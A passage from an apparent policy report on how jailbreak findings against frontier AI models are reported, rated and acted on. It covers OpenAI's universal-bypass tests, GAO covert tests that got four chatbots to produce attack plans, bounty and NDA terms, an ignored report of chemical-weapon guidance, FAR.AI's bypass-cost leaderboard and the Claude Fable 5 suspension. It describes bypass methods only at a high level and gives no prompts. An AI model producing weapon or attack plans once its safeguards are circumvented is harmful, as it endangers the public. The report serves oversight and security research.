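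OpenAI measured that effect on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, using a universal bypass found by its own automated search. The search used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip. With blocking switched off, the strongest GPT-5.6 model solved 83.6% of the tasks without the bypass and 83.0% with it, so the bypass barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards running, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

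This measure is more informative than a time or a yes-or-no answer because it estimates how much work an attacker could get done. OpenAI gives no equivalent figure for the institute's bypasses. The final 0% applies to one attack that OpenAI had found and trained its defences against, and the institute's researchers kept finding others. On a deliberately hard set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring caught 94.8% of high-risk biological activity but only 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity, which is consistent with the institute's success in cyber.

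The testers, however, could watch the monitor's reasoning as they worked, so "within hours" probably understates the time that an equally skilled criminal would need. OpenAI gave four private testing organisations similar access from 3 June.

OpenAI says that it mitigated all the private testers' findings before launch, but of the bypasses the institute reported, it says only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" them. It adds that the institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones. Each new round of testing in effect retested the whole system, and the system failed each time. OpenAI released the models with safeguards that, by its own count, blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as before, and promised further testing. It again rated the models High, not Critical.

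### Why the repairs stayed quiet

Most accounts describe the bypass behind the Fable 5 suspension as narrow, including one that senators repeated in August in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The bypasses of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were universal, so officials would have had more reason to act against OpenAI's models if breadth had determined the response.

Differences in capability do not obviously explain it either. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos, an earlier model in Fable 5's line, in the institute's attack simulations. Fable 5 may have been more capable than both, so a bypass of it could have been more useful to an attacker, but someone would have had to measure the difference in capability for that to be the explanation.

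How the findings were reported is probably a better explanation. The institute reported to engineers who had asked for the test, had set aside time to respond and could reproduce the result. Its researchers had also broken every system they had tried, so they could treat one more universal bypass as evidence that the safeguards needed work, but as little evidence that this model was unusually dangerous. An official who hears about a single bypass through a business partner has no such basis for comparison and may take it for an exceptional failure.

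Timing and the developer's reaction may also have mattered. OpenAI started changing its safeguards while the institute was still testing, whereas CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and disable access to a model already in public use. Nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed the GPT-5.5 repair when that model went on sale, so a visible effort to repair seems to have been enough. This weakens the argument that the government was responding to proven danger.

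Handling findings privately keeps working techniques away from attackers, but it also lets a developer release a model with a known weakness and mention it on page 77 of a document. The institute could put more pressure on developers by publishing whether each model's fix passed a retest.

### The GAO's covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan, the ranking member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked the GAO to examine malicious uses of commercial AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, reports the results. Investigators picked the four most used platforms as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. With expert advice, they chose two scenarios: a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario.

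All four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours, with an attack method and a specific target in a major US city. Two also gave an exact date and time, and one suggested a season. Each platform's safeguards reacted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. The GAO had written almost a year earlier, in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, so it was not surprised that the safeguards failed. The investigation was new in that it also tried to assess the quality of the answers.

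Investigators first worked out which parts of the plans they could safely check, then checked them through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that they consulted the bomb squad commander of a big-city fire department. The GAO's Kevin Walsh said in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) that the experts confirmed the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect. Most bypass reports provide a transcript but don't include this kind of check.

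The investigators did not tell the developers about the tests while they were running them, but they interviewed officials from all four companies for the report. ABC News reports that the GAO shared its findings with companies that asked for them. The published report omits the prompts and attack instructions and labels the platforms A to D, so the public can learn that all four failed but not which one produced which plan. The main recipient was Hassan, who can hold hearings and propose laws but cannot fix the companies' safeguards.

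In response, the companies mostly cited their policies and the limits of any safeguard. All four said their products had improved since the tests. That may well be true, but the GAO tested each platform only once, in the spring, so its results cannot confirm it. Anthropic said it designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can fail. It also disputed the comparison between the models, and one test per platform, spread over two scenarios, is too little to rank them.

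One company reviewed the more than 300 prompts that the GAO had sent it. By its count, a third had drawn benign answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh told FedScoop that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but that the investigators had still obtained what they wanted. Walsh's argument is stronger, because the company counted individual answers while the GAO assessed the finished plan, which can be dangerous even if most of the answers behind it look harmless.

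The choice of scenarios probably made the investigators' work easier. OpenAI's two-layer monitoring covers biology and chemistry, and cybersecurity. A firearms attack on a substation falls outside these areas, and a homemade bomb may too. Protection can be much weaker in categories where a developer has invested little, as Davies's figure of 10 minutes suggests. The GAO's results are therefore weak evidence of how well the same platforms would have resisted a request for help with a virus.

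The GAO described severity in words rather than on a scale. It called the plans viable and concluded that malicious actors who carried them out could have caused "grave harm to the security and economy of the country". That conclusion covers the consequences of a successful attack but not how many people could carry one out. In its summary, the GAO was more measured about capability gain. It acknowledged that the information was not new and said the danger lay in how quickly the platforms assembled it, in hours instead of weeks or months. The time saved is an estimate, because the GAO's outline of its method mentions no comparison group limited to a search engine, which the UK institute's virus study did have.

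By OpenAI's standards for bypasses, the GAO's findings would rank below the institute's, because each showed one harmful plan on one platform and did not establish a technique that works across many requests. But the GAO's findings had a far greater public effect. Associated Press' *Senator Vows AI Hearings After Watchdog Gets Platforms to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2026) reported Hassan's promise of hearings the day the GAO's report came out. She said that the threat was "no longer theoretical" and warned that an attack was a matter of time unless Congress acted. She is expected to lead the Senate's homeland security committee when the Democrats take control of the chamber.

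## Bug bounties and unsolicited reports from independent researchers

The GAO's investigators worked for Congress, and officials from all four companies agreed to talk to them. An independent researcher who finds a bypass can rely only on what the developer has promised outsiders. In software, that promise is usually a bug bounty. OpenAI and Anthropic have adapted bug bounties to cover bypasses, usually with more secrecy than in software, but Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have not. Developers themselves grade the reports they receive, and some researchers who found bypasses say developers use this power to play down the findings.

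### What a software bounty promises

Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security flaws has fairly typical terms. Under the version it posted on the HackerOne platform in May 2026, a finder must supply steps to reproduce the flaw, and only the first person to report it gets the reward. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days, to try to keep the finder informed, and to take no legal action over good-faith research. It asks finders to agree with it on when to publish but leaves them free to report similar flaws to other companies, which it also promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*.

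The terms still favour the company. Anthropic decides at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists. The terms include no appeal and set no deadline for repairs, and the finder may not tell anyone about the flaw until Anthropic confirms in writing. If the finder goes through CERT/CC instead, CERT/CC publishes the flaw after 45 days by default, which puts some pressure on the vendor.

Software bounties generally pay by severity, and the company that pays the bounty also sets the severity rating. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI now offers that sum for exceptional critical findings in its security programme. At the low end, Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that only leads it to describe a risk better in its documentation.

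Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's security bounty covers safeguard bypasses. Anthropic's security terms exclude jailbreaks and harmful answers and give an email address for reporting them. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems specific to AI (OpenAI, 2026). It covers, for example, attacks in which planted text takes over a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. That threshold is a reasonable way to handle attacks that work only intermittently, but OpenAI does not apply it to jailbreaks, which this bounty also excludes.

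OpenAI's explanation is partly about severity. It does not want to pay for reports of a chatbot using rude language or repeating what a search engine would easily find. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and that a discrete step would fix. Requiring a direct link to harm is sensible, but requiring a discrete fix could exclude some of the worst bypasses, because developers often have to retrain a classifier and accept that some variants will still get through.

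### Prizes for universal bypasses

Bypass bounties began as contests. When Anthropic announced one in August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot answers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal bypass in a high-risk area such as chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early round in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a technique that worked on all ten.

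In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with a demonstration version of Claude, and four teams got through all eight levels, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. One team used a universal bypass, another used one the organisers called "borderline-universal", and the other two needed several separate bypasses. Anthropic paid the four teams a total of $55,000.

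In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (May 2025), Anthropic raised its maximum bounty to $25,000, for universal bypasses that could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) misuse. When the round ended, participants moved to a new invite-only programme for Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI's first biology bounty, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), opened in July 2025 and asked for one prompt that would make ChatGPT Agent answer ten biology and chemistry questions. The next round, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), offered $25,000 to the first finder of such a prompt and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several prompts. By April 2026, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had cut the list to five questions and dropped the fixed prize for using several prompts. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a continuing private programme and doubled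 the main reward to $50,000. Since 27 July, the bounty has covered GPT-5.6 instead of GPT-5.5, with later frontier models to follow.

After the June 2026 suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber bypasses of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it much more transparent than the other programmes.

| Term | OpenAI biology bounty | Anthropic CBRN bounty | Anthropic Fable 5 cyber programme |
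|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Researchers whom Anthropic invites, who may apply for an invitation | Anyone |
| What counts as success | A universal bypass that defeats a fixed biology challenge | A bypass that works consistently across many topics and could enable CBRN misuse | A cyber bypass of Fable 5, which need not be universal |
| Payment | $50,000, with smaller awards possible for partial success | Up to $25,000 in the May 2025 round | None |
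| Secrecy | NDA on prompts, answers, findings and communications | NDA, which still applies after a repair | No NDA; the finder agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic |
| Who grades | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Telling other developers | No clear permission | No clear permission | Allowed |
| Telling governments | No clear permission | No clear permission | No NDA to prevent it |

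The OpenAI contest is easy to judge because the finder either gets all the answers or doesn't, but its rules are a poor measure of severity. Someone planning an attack would not mind using three prompts instead of one, and would lose little if the model refused the least important of five questions. Yet with a refusal like that, OpenAI would count the result as partial and pay only at its discretion. The UK institute's researchers count methods that take many exchanges, which is closer to how a patient attacker would work.

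The Fable 5 programme gives researchers a better idea of what Anthropic considers serious. Anthropic published a detailed list of what the model's cyber classifiers should block, and a draft severity scale. It prohibits ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems outright. The classifiers should also block penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a client's systems with permission, because Anthropic cannot yet reliably tell these users from criminals. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is of low concern. Researchers can check a result against this list before submitting it, which those in the CBRN programmes cannot do.

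### What the non-disclosure agreements cover

Anthropic restricts what outside researchers can disclose much more tightly for CBRN safeguard bypasses than for security flaws. Its security terms state that it will "never attempt to restrict" reports of similar flaws to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that its CBRN programme forbids participants from revealing any bypass to outsiders without Anthropic's explicit permission, even after the bypass is fixed. OpenAI's confidentiality wording is at least as broad: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

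Barton-Cooper and Gleave say at one point that these agreements prevent finders from telling governments or other developers, and elsewhere that it is legally ambiguous whether finders may tell other developers. The second description is safer, since a finder could argue that a technique's effect on a rival's model is a separate finding. But few individuals would want to test that argument in court against a company with far more money for lawyers, so the practical effect is much the same as a ban on telling other developers.

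The two authors attribute the difference between Anthropic's programmes to outside pressure. After the suspension, the company needed to show governments and customers that it handled cyber reports well, and it faced no similar crisis over biology. That probably explains the timing, but there is also a safety reason to treat the two areas differently. A software flaw is much less useful to attackers once the maker repairs it, whereas instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced them. A prompt that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's.

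This is a strong reason to keep prompts and answers secret, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept it. It is a much weaker reason to stop a finder from revealing, after the repair, that a universal bypass existed and took the developer four months to fix. That information would help the public judge the developer but be of little use to an attacker.

The agreements may also deter some of the people the programmes need. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 round, commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, complained that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission. One commenter who was interested in the subject wrote that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence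 of how many skilled people stayed away, but a researcher who does not need the money loses little by declining.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who have documented that NDAs have recently spread through ordinary software bounties, replacing the older custom of a limited embargo, so the practice did not begin with AI companies.

Pay also matters, because a finder can sell a technique instead of reporting it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher may turn to the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels. By that reasoning, an unpaid programme for cyber bypasses is a risk, even if its other terms are good. OpenAI's top security payment is more than three times its biology reward. The payments are for different kinds of findings, and a severe security flaw might expose every customer's data, but a researcher skilled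 in both fields has an obvious reason to work on security.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the disclosure programmes of Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, where they exist, explicitly exclude jailbreaks and other problems with model content. The programmes cover conventional security problems such as stolen company data, broken logins and access to other people's accounts.

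Google is the only one of the three whose reasons Barton-Cooper and Gleave give. It argues that repairs are too slow for such programmes to be the right tool, and relies instead on the reporting features in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these features and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. Another form, for content that breaks the law in the user's country, carries a notice that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither form has a place to describe a bypass method rather than a single bad answer. Even if Google is right that repairs are slow, its engineers would need to know the method before they could start one.

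SpaceXAI sends reports about model behaviour to a safety email address. No explanation is given for Meta's exclusion. One possible reason for all three companies is the work of sorting reports. A public programme that pays for forbidden answers would attract many screenshots, and checking those that concern weapons requires experts, who are scarce. That is a reason to set stricter entry requirements, such as a method that works repeatedly, and OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a company can do this.

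The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses developers' safety practices, publishes a risk assessment grade for each developer, but the grade does not capture these differences well. In its Summer 2026 index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received C+, although only OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for bypasses. Meta received D+ and SpaceXAI received D-. The category covers much more than outside reports, so the grade does not show whether a developer will respond to a researcher who reports a dangerous finding.

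Anthropic has two addresses for jailbreak reports, one listed in its security terms and another given to users in its transparency material. In May 2025 it also began accepting reports from people who had found universal bypasses for biological weapons on social media and other public forums. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to disclose a CBRN bypass safely and directly to a developer.

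These routes, however, offer finders little protection. Anthropic's safe harbour and its promise to acknowledge reports within three days apply to its security programme, which excludes jailbreaks. A researcher who emails evidence of a bypass is also admitting to breaking the usage policy.

### An unanswered report to xAI

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, had a universal bypass of a model made by xAI (now SpaceXAI). He emailed the company's safety address because its bounty terms excluded model problems and told finders to report them there. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction.

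He received an automated reply and nothing else. The authors published their account in August 2026, about ten months later.

The company's staff may never have read the message, or they may have read it and decided that the answers were wrong or available elsewhere. They may also have fixed the weakness without telling him. He could have found out whether they had fixed it only by testing the model again, which would have meant trying once more to get weapons advice.

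Barton-Cooper had good reason to redact the answers, since email is a poor way to send weapon instructions, but a chemist at the company could not have confirmed from partly hidden text that the procedure would work. To rate the severity, the company would have had to write back, arrange a secure way to receive the rest and ask an expert to check it. A bounty programme normally provides the first two steps, but sending the report to the safety address apparently led to none of the three.

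His account comes from one side, and neither he nor Gleave mentions an outside expert checking the weapon guidance. Still, the central complaint does not depend on whether the chemistry was correct. A company that invites reports of dangerous behaviour should at least check whether they are true, and xAI never asked him for more information.

The case also shows a difficulty in applying coordinated disclosure to bypasses. A software maker that ignores a report knows the finder can eventually publish it. Barton-Cooper largely lacked this leverage because he could not responsibly publish a working route to chemical weapons advice. A more dangerous finding therefore gives its finder less leverage over an unresponsive developer. He could complain publicly about the silence, as he later did, but only because he had signed no NDA. If he had submitted the same finding through one of the CBRN bounties,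 he would have been more likely to get a reply but less free to say what happened.

### Whether developers understate severity

Gleave's experience suggests that better access to developers does not settle disagreements about severity. FAR.AI tests models for some developers, and Gleave has personal contacts at others. He and Barton-Cooper say that such contacts have been necessary to get findings noticed, but that developers still contest the severity of what FAR.AI reports.

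Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further, arguing that developers have an incentive to understate severity. Their main argument concerns reputation. Developers like to advertise that a model withstood outside testers, as Anthropic did in January 2026 when it reported 1,700 hours without a universal bypass. Admitting that an outsider has found such a bypass undermines the claim. A company can often avoid admitting this by calling a finding narrow or "borderline", or by saying that the answers were not accurate enough to matter.

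Fear of liability could be another motive for underrating reports. The paper cites legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help someone sue it for negligence. It also cites SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, as evidence that developers worry about lawsuits. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 and later retreated from that position, while Anthropic opposed it from the start. OpenAI's testimony shows that it wanted protection from large claims, but not that it rated any report too low. Ignoring a report also creates legal risk, because if an attacker later used the bypass, the unanswered email would be useful evidence for the victims. Fear of liability therefore better explains why a company might discourage reports than why it would underrate those it has already received.

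Saving money on bounties is a developer's weakest motive for avoiding a serious rating. A higher rating can mean a larger bounty, but even $50,000 is small for a frontier developer, and OpenAI chose to double the sum. Developers have more reason to avoid what may follow a serious rating, such as extra work for engineers, a delayed release or, since June 2026, attention from the US government.

The evidence that developers act on these motives is weak and comes mostly from the testimony of finders, who have interests of their own. Gleave does not name a developer, describe a disputed finding or give the two ratings, so nobody else can judge who was right. Confidentiality may well prevent him from sharing these details. He depends on developers for access, which gives him some reason to be restrained in public, but FAR.AI also exists to find weak safeguards and would gain influence if outsiders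 had a larger role in rating severity.

A developer that disputes a finding's severity may be right, because finders can overstate it. A bounty hunter earns more for a universal bypass than for a narrow one, and a researcher who posts on social media gains followers by announcing that the newest model has been broken. Feng and colleagues found a similar tendency in software, where models that read incomplete reports usually rated the flaws too high. Many reports are also weak. Under its security terms, Anthropic may close theoretical or false reports produced by automated scanners or AI systems, which suggests that it receives a fair number of them.

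A public dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether a claimed bypass is real. Shortly after the model's launch in June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator said he had bypassed its safeguards. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that his claim involved sensitive cyber and chemistry topics, and that he also posted what he described as the model's system prompt. Anthropic denied that the posts proved a real jailbreak. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic held that the technique did not meet the threshold for defeating the safety systems, but that neither side fully disclosed the technical details.

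Pliny and Anthropic may both have been telling the truth as they saw it. Pliny could have obtained text that looked forbidden, and Anthropic could have judged that text harmless or available elsewhere. The system prompt would not count as a dangerous disclosure under Anthropic's rules. Someone with no stake in the dispute would have had to examine the answers and compare them with what other tools offered to settle it, but in June there was no public procedure for doing this.

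Developers also sometimes publish embarrassing findings. OpenAI acknowledged the UK institute's universal bypasses in its system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and in 2025 Anthropic paid a contest winner whose technique was only borderline universal. These cases show that the two companies don't always minimise outside findings. They are weaker evidence of how developers treat a private report from someone with no standing, because the findings came from a government body and a public contest, where denial would have been difficult.

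A fair test of whether developers systematically understate severity would compare their rating of each finding with a rating by independent experts who saw the same evidence. Such comparisons exist for ordinary software, where NVD published its disagreements with Wordfence answer by answer. The NDAs on the CBRN programmes prevent finders from assembling a similar record for bypasses. Until developers release one, the claim that they understate severity is plausible but unproven. Even without that proof, someone outside the company should be able to check its ratings, because the company has several reasons to prefer low ones.

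### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal bypass of each of four models. The measure does not depend on a developer's grade. FAR.AI's researchers broke known bypasses into their basic components and built a toolkit that automatically recombined these into many attacks. They sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models under identical conditions and calculated the expected cost of finding a bypass that met FAR.AI's 75% threshold for universality.

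The results, as FAR.AI gives them in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), fell into two groups:

| Model | Developer | Universal bypass found | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | No | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | No | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Yes | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | Yes | $58 for every domain tested, $24 for cyber alone |

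FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable bypasses of the two weaker models. Some used components that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes of searching public forums and code repositories. The organisation says every weakness belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against, so Google and SpaceXAI could close much of the gap without new research.

The two models that withstood the attacks come from the two companies that pay for bypasses. Four models are too few to show that bounties caused the difference, and FAR.AI credits more than a year of investment in layered defences. A company that spends that much on safeguards is probably also more willing to pay people to attack them. Still, the models that most needed outside reports came from companies that exclude such reports from their bounties, which counts against the idea that a developer can do without them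 because its safeguards are already good.

"Held" has a limited meaning here, because the leaderboard estimates only what a low-effort attacker could do with FAR.AI's toolkit. The UK institute had bypassed the safeguards of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. It employs skilled people who adapt to what they see, and it had inside access to OpenAI's monitoring. FAR.AI acknowledges that expertise makes a large difference, and for some models it multiplied the number of universal bypasses about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks and describes the leaderboard as a floor, so a buyer shouldn't take the $14,000 figure as proof of safety.

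The severity of a bypass depends on more than the cost of finding it. A bypass that costs $24 to find makes misuse more likely because it is easy to obtain, but the harm depends on what the model can then do. If Fable 5 is much better at attacking computer networks than Grok 4.5, an expensive bypass of Fable 5 could be worse than a cheap bypass of Grok 4.5. The leaderboard measures success on harmful requests and does not compare the answers with the best help an attacker could get elsewhere. It is most useful for deciding which company's safeguards need attention first.

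FAR.AI is not neutral either, since it tests models before release for many developers. But it gave its best results to two companies whose grading practices its head criticises, which makes simple exaggeration less likely. It also published its method, so a developer that considers its score unfair can challenge particular steps, which bounty hunters cannot do because they have never seen the rubric.

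The Grok result also lends some support to Barton-Cooper's account. Nine months after he wrote to xAI, a Grok model's safeguards were still easy to bypass in every domain FAR.AI tested, including chemical weapons. This is not independent confirmation, because it may not have been the model he reported and his co-author runs the organisation that did the testing. But it makes it less likely that xAI stayed silent because it had already dealt with the problem.

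## The Amazon report and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a bypass and got only an automated reply. Amazon's researchers had much better connections when they found a bypass of Claude Fable 5. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Anthropic's models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke directly to the US Treasury Secretary, and within about a day Fable 5 was offline worldwide. There was no agreed scale for rating a bypass, and the government, Anthropic and the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's paper rated the finding very differently.

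### Two quarrels before the launch

The Trump administration and Anthropic had been quarrelling for months. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they could not agree, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never given a US business. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that this dispute helped create the conditions for the events of June.

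The other dispute was about foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos models. In April Anthropic gave an early version to selected US companies through Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. The government later approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China.

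The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls at that point, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic had cut off the telecoms company without being threatened. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, officials were considering the measure before Amazon bypassed any safeguards.

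On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. S&P Global (2026) reports that it told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before release. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a commentary strongly critical of the government, says the testing process was not due to start until 31 July. Officials later accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the order. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said only that officials knew of the plan and did not object.

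### Amazon's test and Jassy's calls

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, and Amazon's researchers soon found a way past some of its safeguards. Their reason for testing it is unclear. A WIRED journalist passed on one account, that Amazon regularly tests models that run on its software, as Fable does. An anonymous source told thezvi that the White House had asked Amazon to test the model. If that is right, the government had asked for the tests whose result it then treated as a partner's warning. Amazon has confirmed neither account, and its spokesperson said only that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks".

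The date Anthropic received the finding is also uncertain. Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* on 15 June that it was unclear when Amazon had first contacted the company. Three days later, Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon had told Anthropic promptly, before Jassy raised the matter with officials. Anthropic had a paper by the night of 12 June, because it discussed one in a public statement. It had at most three days to assess the finding before the government acted.

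Most accounts put Jassy's conversation with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the bypass during a call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials encouraged him to raise it with Bessent. PBS and a White House official quoted by WIRED date his warning to Friday. In another account, Jassy first called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who did not pick up.

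Accounts of what Jassy said also differ. According to Herrera and Nolan, he described the bypass but stressed that the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models worried him. The Financial Times reported that he had raised those broader concerns rather than anything specific to Anthropic. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources. The difference matters because a general worry about frontier models would not justify action against one company. Even an accurate summary would have passed from a chief executive to a finance official, and neither was likely to explain how the result compared with those of other models.

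At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' sources. Axios did not name the companies or say whether any had found a bypass of its own.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and is the official most directly responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. The government had worked with Anthropic on testing before the launch, so it had some basis for judging the model. But if Jassy first raised the bypass on Thursday, officials had about a day to evaluate that finding.

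### The directive of 12 June

The events of that Friday are easier to reconstruct, although two of the accounts conflict.

| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | An unnamed official, to Axios |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details | An unnamed Anthropic source, to Axios |
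| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the directive | Anthropic's public statement |
| Evening | Amodei tells Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the models will have to go offline, and Lutnick replies that this is the aim | Unnamed people, to the Wall Street Journal and Axios |
| 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops responding | A log kept by the programmer Simon Willison |

A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without warning, which is hard to reconcile with hours of talks that morning. The Decoder places the 90 minutes after the formal order, probably mistakenly, since Axios and Fortune both place the ultimatum before the letter. The log Willison (2026) published in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* shows that the model kept answering for more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

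The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. In it, Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" wherever located. According to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's story on the letter, he gave no basis for the restrictions. He did cite laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

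Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export, so the order applied to many of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The letter's terms still let Americans use the models, but Lutnick's reported reply to Amodei indicates that he wanted a complete shutdown.

Lawyers doubted that the government had this power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, whereas his letter covered foreigners everywhere. Fable 5's users also receive only its answers, not the model itself, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. According to the essay, the government could reply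 that rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, while a company called Legion Legaltech sued over it on 23 June.

Kessler testified that such a letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that no interagency review took place. So nobody outside the Commerce Department had to agree on how serious the bypass was. The department also did not have to explain its reasoning to Anthropic.

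### From standoff to return

David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly its lead official on AI, gave the administration's version of events on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks said the controls were imposed reluctantly and that he wanted them lifted once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

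By Sunday, Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington. The same day, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the controls, according to SC Media. About 100 security professionals had signed by Monday and nearly 150 by Tuesday. On Thursday 18 June, several members of Congress also wrote to the department. In the excerpt released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they call the directive "a significant new application" of export control powers and ask what it means for other AI companies.

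The first talks ended on Tuesday 16 June without a deal. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. By Thursday the two sides were discussing something more achievable, which Politico described as a way to judge future bypasses and decide when the government should step in. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and the White House move from standoff* (2026), which summarises the Politico report, negotiators wanted to consider how far a bypass got past the safeguards, what capabilities it exposed and what the real consequences were. Anthropic and its partners later drafted the CJS scale for the same purpose.

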